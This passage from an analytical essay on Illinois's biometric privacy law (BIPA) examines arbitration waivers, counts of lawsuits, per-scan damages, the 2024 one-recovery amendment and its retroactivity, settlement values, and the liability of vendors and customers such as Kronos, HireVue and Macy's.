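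Arbitration clauses, by contrast, discourage claims, at least at first. They send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and companies usually combine them with a class waiver, in which the customer or worker agrees to bring claims only individually. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court enforced such a waiver against consumers despite a contrary state rule, and in 2018 it did the same for employment contracts. Since hardly anyone would pursue $1,000 alone, a company whose users have all accepted a waiver might expect almost no claims.

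Plaintiffs' lawyers can make individual claims expensive for companies through mass arbitration, in which a law firm recruits thousands of people, often through online advertising, and files a nearly identical claim for each. Squire Patton Boggs' *2025 year in review biometric privacy litigation* (2025) explains that the company normally owes fees to the arbitration provider whether or not the claims have merit, and that these fees often run into millions of dollars. For example, a hypothetical 3,000 claims with a fee of $2,000 each would cost the company $6 million before an arbitrator considered any of them, twice what the claimants would receive if each won $1,000. Squire Patton Boggs, which defends companies in these proceedings, reports that BIPA claims had become a regular part of mass arbitrations by 2025. The firm reasonably objects that the fees push companies to settle even flawed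 claims, but the companies chose to have each claim heard separately.

A waiver therefore protects a small employer better than a large consumer company, because a law firm needs many claimants to make the fees a serious burden. It gives no protection against people who never agreed to it, such as those whose faces a company copied from another website. In this respect, a company with a secret database is more exposed than one that deals openly with the users of its phone app, who have probably accepted its terms.

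The last limit is geographical, because Illinois courts presume that a state law does not apply outside the state unless the legislature clearly says so, and BIPA does not. Under *Avery v. State Farm*, a 2005 consumer case, the events behind a claim must have occurred "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. That test is easy to apply to a time clock in Chicago but harder to apply to online services, because a person in Illinois may upload a photograph that a computer in another state turns into a face template.

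Google tried this defence in *Rivera v. Google* (2017), but a federal judge in Chicago refused to dismiss the case because the plaintiffs lived in Illinois and their photographs had been taken and uploaded there. Another judge let a Florida man's claim against the photo service Shutterfly proceed because somebody in Illinois had uploaded his picture. Neither ruling finally decided where the scanning had happened. The rule mostly reduces N, because a company with a national database can usually exclude people who have no connection to Illinois. It also gives the company something to dispute with documents and expert witnesses, which may lower the settlement. It does little to reduce p for a product with many users in the state.

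### What the federal cases look like

*The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed count of who sues over what. The researchers work for Analysis Group, a consultancy that supplies economic analysis for litigation. Their reviewers went through 909 BIPA cases filed in federal court between January 2015 and the start of September 2024, taken from a commercial database of court records, and recorded the type of biometric data, the defendant's industry, and whether the plaintiff was a worker or a consumer.

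They found 12 federal cases filed in 2018 and 173 in 2020. They attribute the rise mainly to *Rosenbach*, and the timing fits, particularly as the appellate ruling that *Rosenbach* overturned was discouraging suits in 2018. But federal case counts are an imperfect measure of the effect of a ruling about state law because, as they note, BIPA class actions typically start in state court and reach federal court when the defendant removes them. *Bryant*, in May 2020, made it easier for companies to keep consent claims in federal court, so some of the increase may come from cases moving out of state court.

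Fingerprints featured in 52 percent of the cases, face geometry in 40 percent, hand geometry in 11 percent, voiceprints in 7 percent and iris scans in 1 percent. The figures add up to more than 100 percent because some cases involved several types. Workers brought 58 percent of the cases and consumers 42 percent. Fingerprints were at issue in 83 percent of the workers' cases and faces in 84 percent of the consumers' cases, including some about apps that let shoppers try on glasses or make-up on screen.

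Fensom and colleagues suggest that workers sue more often than consumers because they are less free to decline a scan. A simpler explanation is that workers know who is scanning them, and the employer has a list of everyone else it scans. Both may be right, and the data cannot distinguish between them.

Manufacturing and retail together accounted for 44 percent of the cases. The manufacturing defendants made products ranging from baked goods to aerospace parts, but 100 of the 240 cases in that sector were classified under computer equipment, and most of those were against vendors of biometric technology. The true number of suits involving vendors is probably higher, because when a worker sued both an employer and the maker of its time clock, the reviewers assigned the case to the employer's industry.

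The scarcity of iris cases suggests that lawsuits seldom involve scanners bought by governments. Iris scans made up 13 percent of the biometrics used for authentication between 2004 and 2016, according to earlier research cited in the study, but only 1 percent of the lawsuits. The study attributes this gap to the disproportionate use of iris scanners in immigration control and law enforcement, and to BIPA's exemption of state and local agencies. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and the first is not specific to Illinois.

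The types of case also changed with the products people used. Between 2020 and 2022 fingerprint cases fell sharply, and face and voice cases took their place. The researchers link this to the pandemic, when many people worked from home and businesses avoided shared scanners. Suits over software that watches students during online exams rose from one in 2020 to eight in 2021. Workers' cases recovered in 2023, after the first BIPA trial ended in a large verdict against a railway. Voiceprint cases have increased since 2016 as call centres and voice assistants have spread.

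The study's main gap is that it excludes state court cases, because systematic records were unavailable. Those cases probably differ from the ones it includes. Cases against small employers may never reach the $5 million needed for removal to federal court, and lawyers can keep cases in state court by writing complaints like the one in *Thornley*. The percentages therefore describe suits that are larger or easier to remove. The study's total for 2024 is also a projection from the first eight months.

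### Counting the suits

Duane Morris counts class actions in both state and federal courts, according to the litigation news site Legal Newsline. Biometric Update's *BIPA filings in federal court down* gives a third set of numbers, which Bloomberg Law compiled from federal courts only, and the three sets differ widely.

| Year | Duane Morris, state and federal | Analysis Group, federal | Bloomberg Law, federal |
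|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Fewer than 60 | – | – |
| 2018 | – | 12 | – |
| 2020 | More than 300 | 173 | Nearly 90 |
| 2021 | More than 300 | – | About 75 |
| 2022 | 362 | – | About 75 |
| 2023 | 417 | – | About 80 |
| 2024 | 427 | – | 13 in the first quarter |
| 2025 | 150 | – | – |

The Duane Morris series supports the view that *Rosenbach* mattered. Its count of suits rose from fewer than 60 in 2017 to more than 300 in 2019. The count includes state courts, so cases moving between courts cannot alone explain the rise. Maatman and Riley put the average at about two suits a year from 2008 to 2016, which is consistent with there being none before 2015.

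The twofold difference between two counts of federal cases in 2020 is harder to explain. Trackers may or may not include cases that began in state court and were removed to federal court. Some count only class actions, while others count any complaint that mentions the Act. A search of docket labels will also miss cases that a search of the complaints would find. These differences matter when someone uses a single series to show a trend. The 13 cases Bloomberg counted in the first quarter of 2024 were the fewest since 2019, yet Duane Morris recorded more suits that year than in any earlier year it lists.

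Nearly all the trackers show that filings fell after August 2024, when Illinois limited each person to one recovery instead of one for every scan. Duane Morris's count fell 65 percent in 2025. Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) also found a significant decrease, and Mondaq (2025) put it at 59 percent. Squire Patton Boggs counted "at least 100" class actions in 2025, a minimum consistent with 150, but wrote that filings had increased.

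Maatman and Riley credit the amendment. They argue that lawyers moved to more lucrative statutes, above all a 1967 California wiretapping law that offers $5,000 per violation and that plaintiffs now use against website pixels. Landes and Posner's theory would predict this, since private enforcers follow the reward. However, lawyers interviewed by Lexology thought other factors contributed too. One possibility is that more companies now collect releases, leaving fewer to sue. The counts cannot settle this because they show only how many companies were sued, while p, the chance that a violator is sued, also depends on how many broke the law. If violations fell as fast as lawsuits, a company that still ignores the Act faces the same risk as before.

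Duane Morris publishes its totals in January, so there is no comparable figure for 2026 yet. In April the Seventh Circuit applied the one-recovery limit to older cases too. The law firm Benesch expects fewer new suits as a result, and points out that some class actions will no longer reach the $5 million threshold for federal court. At $1,000 a person, a class now needs more than 5,000 members to exceed that threshold. The number of federal suits would therefore fall even if lawyers filed as many suits overall as before.

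Plaintiffs were still filing claims frequently, according to Sidley Austin's note to clients, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*. Paul Hastings' *Double trouble where biometrics and AI converge exposure compounds* describes suits moving from time clocks to virtual make-up and then to AI notetakers, with plaintiffs alleging that Fireflies.ai and Otter.ai make voiceprints to identify speakers in meetings. In August, Kimery (2026) reported a proposed class action against Walmart in *Walmart sued over alleged voiceprint collection from customer calls*.

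Legal Newsline sees suits against the Chicago Cubs baseball club as a sign that lawyers are adapting to the amendment. That is plausible, because the amendment changed their incentives. When every scan counted separately, a few hundred workers clocking in four times a day could produce an enormous claim. Now that each person counts only once, a lawyer looking for a large case has more reason to pursue products that scan crowds.

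## What a violation costs

BIPA allows $1,000 or $5,000 for "each violation", but for fifteen years it was unclear what counted as one. A worker who scanned a finger twice a day without signing a release might have suffered a single violation or about five hundred a year. Counting per scan instead of per person can multiply d, the damages for each person in the formula for expected liability, by more than a thousand.

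### The first trial

BNSF, a freight railway, had automated gates at its Illinois rail yards where truck drivers identified themselves with a fingerprint. Richard Rogers, one of the drivers, sued in 2019 on behalf of all of them because they had not given written consent. In October 2022 this became the first BIPA class action to reach a jury verdict. After deliberating for about an hour, the jurors found that BNSF had recklessly or intentionally broken the law 45,600 times. Judge Matthew Kennelly entered judgment for $228 million, or $5,000 per violation.

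The figure of 45,600 was the estimated number of drivers who had registered their fingerprints, so the jury had in effect counted one violation per driver. Drivers who returned to a yard scanned again. If each had scanned ten times, counting every scan as a violation would have brought the total to $2.28 billion.

In June 2023 Kennelly let the finding of liability stand but threw out the damages. He had multiplied the number of violations by $5,000, treating that amount as mandatory, but the Illinois Supreme Court had since written that damages under the Act are discretionary. Kennelly concluded that BNSF had a constitutional right to have a jury choose the amount, and ordered a second trial on damages alone. BNSF settled a few months later for $75 million, about a third of the original award, or $1,645 per driver before legal fees.

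### Every scan a violation

*Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) changed Kennelly's mind. Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant for White Castle, a hamburger chain whose employees scanned a fingerprint to see their pay stubs and use the company's computers. An outside vendor checked each scan. Cothron sued in 2018. White Castle argued that the deadline had passed years earlier, because the only violation had occurred at her first scan after the Act took effect in 2008. The Seventh Circuit asked the Illinois Supreme Court to decide when such a claim arises.

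The court held, by four votes to three, that a new claim arises each time a company scans a fingerprint or sends it to someone else without consent. The Act forbids a company to "collect" or "capture" biometric data without a release, and the majority reasoned that White Castle's system had to capture the fingerprint again each time it recognised an employee. White Castle warned that damages for as many as 9,500 current and former workers could exceed $17 billion, which is about $1.8 million a worker, or roughly 1,800 scans at $1,000 each. The majority answered that the Act's text was clear and invited the legislature to reconsider the damages.

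Justice David Overstreet wrote for the three dissenters that a person loses control of a fingerprint only once, and that the company gains nothing new when an employee scans the same finger again. He also warned that plaintiffs would have a reason to delay suing while violations accumulated, and doubted that legislators had meant to expose ordinary employers to ruin.

The dissent has the better account of the harm. Per-scan counting also ties liability to how often a company uses a product, which is a poor measure of how intrusive the product is. An employee who has used a time clock for a year may have hundreds of claims, while a stranger whose face a company copied once from the internet may have only one. But per-scan counting gives a company that is already breaking the law a reason to stop. If only the first scan counts, an employer that has scanned its whole staff without consent adds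 nothing to its statutory damages by scanning them again, unless continuing turns a negligent violation into a reckless one.

White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, to be shared among some 9,700 workers. Each worker's share was $969 before fees, close to the damages for one negligent violation. The settlement was less than a tenth of one percent of the $17 billion possible under per-scan counting. Per-scan counting seems to have mattered mainly as a threat in negotiations. Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* complains that plaintiffs' lawyers used the prospect of "annihilative damages" to inflate their demands, especially just before a trial or a ruling on whether a case could proceed as a class action. The complaint is plausible, but the threat did not inflate the settlement in White Castle's case, which established the per-scan rule.

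### One recovery per person

The Illinois General Assembly accepted the court's invitation, and its amendment took effect on August 2, 2024. Under the new wording, a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method commits a single violation of the consent requirement, and the person is entitled to "at most, one recovery". A parallel rule covers repeated disclosures of the same data to the same recipient. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature counts as a written release, which makes it easier for employers and app companies to comply.

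The radio station Cities 92.9 reported a surge of lawsuits between the legislature's vote for the change and the governor's signature, as plaintiffs tried to file while they could still argue for damages on every scan.

The limit is narrower than its usual summary, "one recovery per person". Duffy, Ortiz and Moore (2026) point out in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* that it does not expressly cover claims about missing deletion policies, profiting from biometric data or poor security. An employer that replaces a fingerprint clock with a face scanner has used two methods of collection and may owe two recoveries. An employer that sends fingerprints to two recipients, such as a payroll company and a separate data host, may also owe two. Workers can still seek compensation for an actual loss, their legal fees and an injunction.

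Suppose an employee scans a finger on arriving and leaving, 250 days a year for three years, which makes 1,500 scans. The employer never obtained a release, sent every scan to one outside vendor without consent, and published no deletion policy. The table is based on the assumption that the missing policy counts as one violation under either rule.

| Claim | Per scan, negligent | Per scan, reckless | One recovery, negligent | One recovery, reckless |
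|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection without a release | $1.5 million | $7.5 million | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Disclosure to the vendor | $1.5 million | $7.5 million | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| No deletion policy | $1,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $3.001 million | $15.005 million | $3,000 | $15,000 |

The amendment reduces this employee's maximum claim by a factor of about a thousand, but it doesn't change the maximum for someone a company scanned only once. It therefore reduced potential liability most for time clocks and very little for products that take one template from each of many strangers. If damages should be higher where violations are harder to detect, this change is in the right direction, because workers can see the time clock.

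### Old cases and the new rule

The legislature did not say whether the amendment applied to suits already in court. According to Cities 92.9, everyone agreed that it covered suits filed afterwards, so the dispute concerned only the older ones. These included many of the suits with the largest potential awards.

Judges in the same federal court in Chicago disagreed about whether the new limit applied to old cases. On November 13, 2024, in *Gregg v. Central Transport*, a judge limited a worker to one award for each of three provisions. As the law firm ZwillGen explains, this capped the total at $15,000, too little for a federal court to keep the case. According to McGuireWoods (2024), another law firm, the judge reasoned that the old text was ambiguous and that the amendment provided the clarification the state's highest court had asked for. Nine days later, in *Schwartz v. Supply Network*,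 Judge Georgia Alexakis presumed that legislators who amend a law mean to change it, and refused to apply the new limit to an old case. In March 2025, the court decided in *Gregg* that the amendment did not cover that case after all.

Other rulings followed *Schwartz*, including one from an Illinois state court mentioned in Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit*. Defendants in three federal cases then appealed. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, said that the railway Union Pacific had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times as he entered and left its sites. At $5,000 a scan, that came to $7.5 million. John Gregg alleged at least 700 violations. Brandon Willis sought to represent a class of more than 2,800 people, according to Liljestrand's *A Significant Win for Illinois Businesses*.

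Per-scan damages grow quickly in the Willis case. With 2,800 workers and $5,000 a scan, the total passes $1 billion once each worker has scanned 72 times, which takes 36 working days at two scans a day. If each worker can recover only once for collection without a release, the maximum is $14 million however long they work there. At the February 2026 hearing, one judge remarked that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change" (Bott, 2026, *7th Circ. Takes Up BIPA Amendment's Retroactivity*).

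When an Illinois amendment does not specify which cases it covers, courts apply it to pending cases if it is procedural and only to later events if it is substantive. Illinois courts treat a change that affects only remedies as procedural. On April 1, 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, the Seventh Circuit unanimously held that the amendment was such a change. The legislature had placed it in section 20, which covers damages, and its wording concerned what a person may recover. The duties in section 15 stayed the same, so a company that needed a release before the amendment still needed one afterwards.

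The plaintiffs made four arguments:

- ***Cothron* had already made each scan a violation.** The amendment therefore turned thousands of violations into one, which was a change of substance. The court replied that *Cothron* had decided only when claims arise, for the purpose of deadlines, and had not decided how many awards a plaintiff should get. Fisher Phillips' *Major Biometric Win for Business in Illinois* adds the court's observation that the word "violation" appears in section 20 but not in section 15.
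- **Illinois had abandoned the theory behind the rule on remedies.** Its courts used to ask whether a new law took away a "vested right", meaning one that already belonged to somebody. They no longer decide these cases that way, and the plaintiffs argued that the practice of treating remedies as procedure should have gone too. DLA Piper's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA's 2024 Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) records that the court disagreed.
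- **Lower damages change how people behave outside court.** The plaintiffs said that this made the amendment substantive. The court rejected this argument as well.
- **The constitution protected their claims.** The court answered that nobody in Illinois has a vested right to a particular remedy. Damages under BIPA are discretionary, so the plaintiffs had never been sure of receiving any.

The first argument is stronger than the court's answer suggests. Besides limiting awards, the amendment specifies that a company which scans someone repeatedly "has committed a single violation" of the consent requirement in section 15, and Alexakis had relied on this redefinition in *Schwartz*. But *Cothron* began as a dispute about a deadline, and the sentence about a single violation leads directly to the limit on recovery. An Illinois judge could reasonably accept or reject the argument.

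The third argument is about deterrence more generally. Cutting damages for old scans cannot change what companies did in 2019, but it can change what they expect in the future. A company that paid to comply because it feared per-scan damages now has less to show for the expense, while one that ignored the law owes less than it had reason to fear. If companies come to expect legislators to reduce very large liabilities after the fact, the next large penalty will deter them less.

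*Clay* binds federal trial judges in Illinois but not Illinois state courts. In that case, the Seventh Circuit was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule. Cities 92.9 noted that some observers had expected the Seventh Circuit to ask that court directly, as it had in *Cothron*. Mondaq's *Seventh Circuit Weighs In on Critical BIPA Retroactivity Question* describes the result as contrary to the emerging consensus among trial judges. After the ruling, Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* noted that no Illinois appellate court had addressed the question. In late June 2026, Duffy and colleagues still warned that state courts could disagree.

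*Clay* may send cases back to state courts. A single plaintiff who sues a company from another state in federal court generally needs more than $75,000 at stake, and Reginald Clay's $7.5 million claim may now be worth $5,000. The Seventh Circuit told the trial judges that they might have to reconsider whether they could keep such cases. A claim that is too small for federal court could therefore be worth millions again before a state judge who prefers the reasoning in *Schwartz*. The risk applies only to suits filed before August 2024, and it will shrink as they end.

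Large classes remain possible. Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row* reports that a federal judge has since allowed Willis to represent his fellow workers, even though the class might include people who had signed consent forms. Experts cited in Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) expected *Clay* to lower settlement values.

### What companies have paid

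Nearly all BIPA class actions that succeed end in a settlement, so settlements are a better guide to the cost of a violation than the statute. The best known involves Facebook, which made face templates from users' photographs to suggest whom to tag. In January 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $550 million. Judge James Donato asked why people entitled to at least $1,000 should accept so much less, and the company added $100 million. The final $650 million came to about $94 for each of the roughly 6.9 million class members.

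The table divides other settlement funds in the same way, before legal fees and administrative costs. Kronos and ADP supply time clocks to employers.

| Company | Fund | People in the class | Fund per person | Share of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | $75 million | 45,600 | $1,645 | 164% |
| White Castle | $9.4 million | 9,700 | $969 | 97% |
| Facebook | $650 million | 6.9 million | $94 | 9% |
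| Kronos | $15.3 million | 172,000 | $89 | 9% |
| ADP | $25 million | 320,000 | $78 | 8% |
| Snap | $35 million | 3.8 million | $9 | 1% |
| TikTok | $92 million | 89 million | $1 | 0.1% |

The TikTok figure needs some adjustment because the suit combined BIPA with other privacy claims and covered users across the United States, only about 1.4 million of whom were in Illinois. The settlement gave each Illinois claimant six times as much as a claimant elsewhere. If everyone had claimed, each Illinois user would have received just under $6, still less than 1 percent of $1,000.

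Google's $100 million settlement in 2022 does not fit in the table because the class was hard to count. It included every Illinois resident who appeared in a picture on Google Photos during a seven-year period, whether or not they had an account. The fund came to $100 per person if there were a million such people, but closer to $10 if they included most of the state's more than 12 million residents.

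People who file claims receive more than these averages because only claimants share the fund. Roughly a fifth of the Facebook class received about $397 each. Fewer than 2 percent of the TikTok class filed claims, and Illinois claimants got about $167 each. Google paid its claimants about $95 each. For deterrence, the size of the fund matters more than these individual payments, since the company pays the same total whether one person in five claims or everyone does.

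### The discount for large classes

The two companies with fewer than 50,000 people in the class paid about $1,000 a person or more, and the rest paid less than $100 a person. Some of the larger classes may have received less because consumer cases are weaker. Facebook and Snap could dispute whether the Act covers photographs, where the scanning took place and whether the data identified anyone, whereas White Castle's employees plainly scanned their fingers. That would not explain why Kronos and ADP, whose products were ordinary time clocks, also paid less than $100 a person. But their cases do not prove that size alone explains the discount, because it was uncertain whether the maker of a clock is liable for what an employer does with it.

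Class size must explain some of the small settlement per person. The Facebook class could have claimed $6.9 billion at $1,000 each, or $34.5 billion at $5,000 each, which is nearly twice the company's profit for 2019. Both sides knew that a judge was unlikely to order such a payment and that an appeal would follow if one did, so the threat added little to the settlement. The class's lawyers also had less reason to hold out for more, because a percentage of a very large fund is a large fee even when each client gets little. Because few people file claims, a modest fund can still pay a respectable amount to those who do, which makes the settlement easier for a judge to approve.

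How far a case has progressed also affects how much a company pays to settle. Facebook paid about ten times as much per person as Snap, although its class was larger. By the time it settled, Facebook had failed to stop the class action in the Ninth Circuit, and the US Supreme Court had just declined to hear its appeal, so a trial was close. BNSF, the only company in the table to settle after a jury had found it liable, paid the most per person.

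In the formula, r falls as N rises. A company that scans ten times as many people should expect to pay more in total, but perhaps not ten times as much, so each additional person scanned costs it less. If that pattern holds, employers with a few thousand workers pay the most per person, and the companies that collect the most data pay the least.

The Facebook settlement also suggests that current cases could settle for far less than their headline figures. If the $32.5 billion claim against Apple that Young reported covers 6.5 million people, with one violation each, Apple would settle for about $610 million at Facebook's rate, less than 2 percent of the claim.

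### Discretion and due process

Under the statute, a winning plaintiff "may" recover damages, and the majority in *Cothron* read this to mean that courts need not award them. It wrote that a trial court could choose a sum that compensated the class and deterred future violations without destroying the defendant's business. The Seventh Circuit went a little further in *Clay*. As Sidley Austin notes, it read the statutory figures as a maximum, so a court could award less than $1,000 a person, or nothing.

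It is less clear who has this discretion. *Clay* refers to trial judges fashioning the remedy, while Kennelly held in the BNSF case that the amount was for a jury. Companies might prefer a judge, given the outcome of the only trial among the three disputes described here. Discretion could also weaken deterrence. If courts reduce an award to what a company can survive, a poorly funded start-up will pay less than a rich one for the same conduct. Start-ups would then have even less reason to worry about liabilities beyond their assets, the problem that Shavell described.

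The last limit on damages is the constitutional guarantee of due process. An Arkansas railway had overcharged passengers by 66 cents, and in 1919 the US Supreme Court let each of them collect a $75 penalty. It held that a statutory penalty is unconstitutional only if it is wholly disproportionate to the offence and obviously unreasonable, and that the public's interest in uniform fares counted along with the passenger's loss. A penalty of $1,000 for one fingerprint is probably constitutional under that standard.

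A company has a better argument when each sum is lawful but the total is enormous. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit reviewed a $925 million award against ViSalus, a marketing company, for about 1.85 million automated calls, at $500 each. It sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the total was unconstitutional. The Seventh Circuit was less sympathetic in 2020, in a telemarketing case that public authorities brought against the satellite broadcaster Dish Network. It reasoned that a company that breaks the law millions of times cannot complain that the penalties add up. The Seventh Circuit's decisions bind federal judges in Illinois, so a company facing a very large BIPA award there would do better to rely on the judge's or jury's discretion than on the Constitution.

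## Whether the vendor or its customer pays

When a worker clocks in with a finger, at least three companies may handle the data: the employer, the vendor of the time clock, and a cloud host that stores the vendor's files. Under BIPA, each company is liable for its own handling of the data, so a worker who never signed a release may have one claim against the employer and another against the vendor. The 2024 limit on damages for repeated scans does not clearly merge the two claims, because they are against different companies.

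### Collecting, possessing and profiting

Four of the five duties in section 15 fall on any company "in possession" of biometric data. The fifth, the duty to obtain a release, falls on a company that wants to "collect, capture, purchase, receive through trade, or otherwise obtain" the data. Some courts therefore require a company to obtain a release only if it took an active step to get the data.

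An employer that installs a scanner and tells its staff to use it has plainly taken a step to collect their biometric data, but a more distant company, such as a franchisor, may not have. Privacy World's *Federal Court Rejects Terms in Franchise Agreement Retaining Data Access Rights* (2022) describes a suit against Sky Zone, a trampoline park franchisor. A franchisee had put a worker's biometric data into its own computer system, and the franchise agreement gave Sky Zone a right of access. The court held that this right was not enough to support a claim that Sky Zone had collected the data.

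HP had less success with the same defence, according to the law firm Sandberg Phoenix. It had supplied a franchisor with sales registers that franchisees' workers unlocked by fingerprint, and a worker alleged that the system made templates of the prints. The judge let the claim continue without rejecting the active-step test. The outcome therefore depends largely on how data moves through a vendor's system, which an outsider seldom knows when drafting a complaint. A vendor with a good defence may have to pay for discovery before it can prove its case.

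A cloud host appears to possess the files because it stores them on its machines, but the vendor put them there. Under the active-step test, the host would therefore need a deletion policy but not a release. The vendor may have made an unlawful disclosure by sending the files to the host.

Vendors and hosts that move a case to federal court can also end up defending it in both federal and state court because of the federal injury requirement. Orrick's *District Court denies defendant's motion to dismiss Illinois BIPA class action* (2021) reports that a judge kept one claim against a timekeeping company and sent two others back to state court. The judge in *Jones v. Microsoft Corporation*, a suit against a company whose cloud service hosts other firms' data, also sent part of the case back.

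### Time-clock vendors

An early ruling in a suit against Kronos suggested that vendors might largely escape the consent requirement. The plaintiff, Namuwonge, sued over the fingerprint clock at a company called Brookdale. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman dismissed the consent claim because the complaint showed Brookdale collecting the prints with a system supplied by Kronos, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kronos Gets Privacy Claims Pared Back in Biometric Class Suit*. Coleman also dismissed the request for damages based on reckless or intentional violations, which cut the possible award from $5,000 to $1,000.

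In April 2020 Gary Feinerman, another judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, refused to dismiss a similar suit, *Figueroa v. Kronos Incorporated*. His ruling let two workers continue suing Kronos for collecting their fingerprints and for passing them to firms that hosted the data. Winter, Schreiber and McCarthy (2020), lawyers at Holland & Knight, told clients that the ruling made the vendor, as well as the employer, responsible for obtaining consent.

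A vendor never meets its customers' workers, but it can still arrange for their consent by putting a consent form on the time clock's screen, or by refusing to activate the clock until the customer agrees to collect releases that name the vendor.

Kronos settled before a trial could establish whether it had collected anything. The plaintiffs' request for approval of the settlement, in *Figueroa v. Kronos Incorporated* (2022), was item 342 on the court's docket, so the defence had probably been expensive. Smaller vendors have paid less than the $15.3 million from Kronos and the $25 million from ADP:

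- Ceridian agreed to pay $3.5 million. Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy settlement to set high bar for payouts* quotes the plaintiffs' lawyers as calling it the highest payment per person in a vendor case up to then.
- Accu-Time agreed to pay $1.5 million over clocks at several employers, according to ClassAction.org's *$1.5M Accu-Time Settlement Ends Litigation Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection*.
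- WorkEasy agreed to pay $1.685 million. Class members receive their money in yearly instalments over five years, as ClassAction.org's *$1.685M WorkEasy Settlement Resolves Litigation* explains, which suggests that the company could not easily pay at once.
- ZK Technology agreed to pay $635,160 to the Illinois workers of a single customer, Alliance Ground International. Gendron (2026), in *ZK Technology $635,160 Biometric Privacy Settlement*, gives an estimate of $800 to $2,000 for each person who files a claim. A court scheduled the final approval hearing for November 23, 2026.

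A vendor faces claims from the workers of all its customers, so one missing consent screen costs it far more in total than a missing form costs any one employer, even if the vendor pays less per person. The vendor can also fix the problem for every customer at once.

Plaintiffs sometimes collect from both the vendor and its customer. Lytx makes cameras that monitor truck drivers' faces, and a judge approved its $4.25 million settlement in July 2025. The transport company in the same lawsuit had already paid $56,800 for 71 people, or $800 each, according to Mealey's *Driver AI Surveillance Data Collection Class Suit Settled With Lytx For $4.25M* (2025). In the *Bryant* vending machine case, Compass and its supplier 365 Retail agreed to a joint $6.8 million settlement without disclosing how they would divide it, according to Biometric Update's *Proposed $6.8M settlement reached in biometric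 vending machines data privacy suit*. Outsiders therefore often can't tell which company a settlement deterred.

### HireVue and the reach of Illinois courts

Utah-based HireVue sells employers software for video interviews. An optional component used artificial intelligence to assess candidates' personality, emotional intelligence and other traits. Six Illinois residents sued HireVue, alleging that it had scanned their faces without consent. HireVue replied that Illinois courts had no power over it because it had no meaningful presence in the state.

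Judge Jeremy Daniel disagreed in *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc.* (2024), a federal case. HireVue had knowingly sold its software to a company headquartered in Chicago, which used it to interview one of the plaintiffs. Daniel distinguished earlier cases in which customers had allegedly used a vendor's technology in Illinois without the vendor's knowledge. This distinction gives a vendor that sells through resellers a reason not to ask where its products end up.

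Daniel let the claims about consent, disclosure and the missing deletion policy proceed but dismissed the claim that HireVue had profited from biometric data. HireVue's customers had paid for software, and the complaint did not show that the company had sold or otherwise profited from the face data itself.

Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reported that the remaining plaintiffs dropped the federal case in January 2026, two months after Daniel refused to dismiss a revised complaint. On June 25, a state judge in Lake County, Illinois, preliminarily approved a $3.75 million settlement and scheduled the final hearing for October 28. HireVue, not the employers that used its software, agreed to pay the settlement. Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026) estimates that each claimant will receive about $150.

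The settlement covers only interviews that used models that allegedly analysed a candidate's face or voice. HireVue denies that it collected or possessed biometric data under the Act. It says it began phasing out the models in 2020 and retired the last by February 2023. The federal case dates from 2022, so it cannot explain why the phase-out began, though it may have led HireVue to finish sooner.

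### Macy's as a customer

Macy's, the department store chain, bought access to Clearview's face search to identify people in its security camera footage. The plaintiffs alleged that the company had run more than 6,000 searches. Macy's answered that it had only uploaded photographs and did not possess anyone's biometric data.

In January 2022, a federal court let the BIPA claims in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* proceed. Judge Coleman, who had dismissed the consent claim against Kronos, held that Macy's had allegedly bought access to the database to obtain its biometric data. This is consistent with the Kronos ruling because BIPA specifically mentions purchasing. Coleman also found it reasonable to infer that Macy's had profited from the data by reducing theft.

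The inference about profit is harder to defend. Nearly every customer buys a biometric product to save money, including an employer that wants to stop workers from clocking in for each other. If saving money counts as profiting from the data, that employer breaks the law even if every worker has signed a release, because the ban on profiting has no exception for consent. Yet the Act expressly lets employers make a release a condition of the job, so Daniel's narrower reading in the HireVue case fits the Act better. Both rulings decided only whether the complaints could proceed, so neither settles the question.

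The consent claim alone could have exposed many other customers to liability. The plaintiffs sued Macy's as the representative of a proposed class of private Clearview users, and Law Street Media's *N.D. Ill. Court Forecloses Macy's Interlocutory Appeal in Clearview AI MDL* puts the size of that class at about 200. When the plaintiffs later tried to add Walmart, Home Depot, AT&T and three other companies by name, Coleman refused because the plaintiffs had waited too long, Law360 reported.

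Macy's joined the settlement that the district court approved in March 2025 in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*. All four ways of paying the class depended on Clearview's shares, its revenue or a sale of the company. The fund therefore relied on a start-up that could not afford a large payment, even though Macy's, a national retailer, was also a defendant. Some lawyers had wanted to pursue Clearview's customers instead, according to the Seventh Circuit's opinion in the same case by Hamilton (2026). The appeals court vacated the approval in July 2026 for other reasons, which reopened the claims against Macy's.

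Shavell's idea of extending liability beyond an insolvent wrongdoer applies to customers such as Macy's, because they have money and can stop buying. A customer that searches Clearview's database for shoplifters can hardly obtain releases from everyone in it, so if the customer is liable at all, it can safely avoid liability only by canceling its subscription. Customer liability could therefore deter a vendor that has too little money to be deterred by damages against it.

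### The exemption for financial institutions

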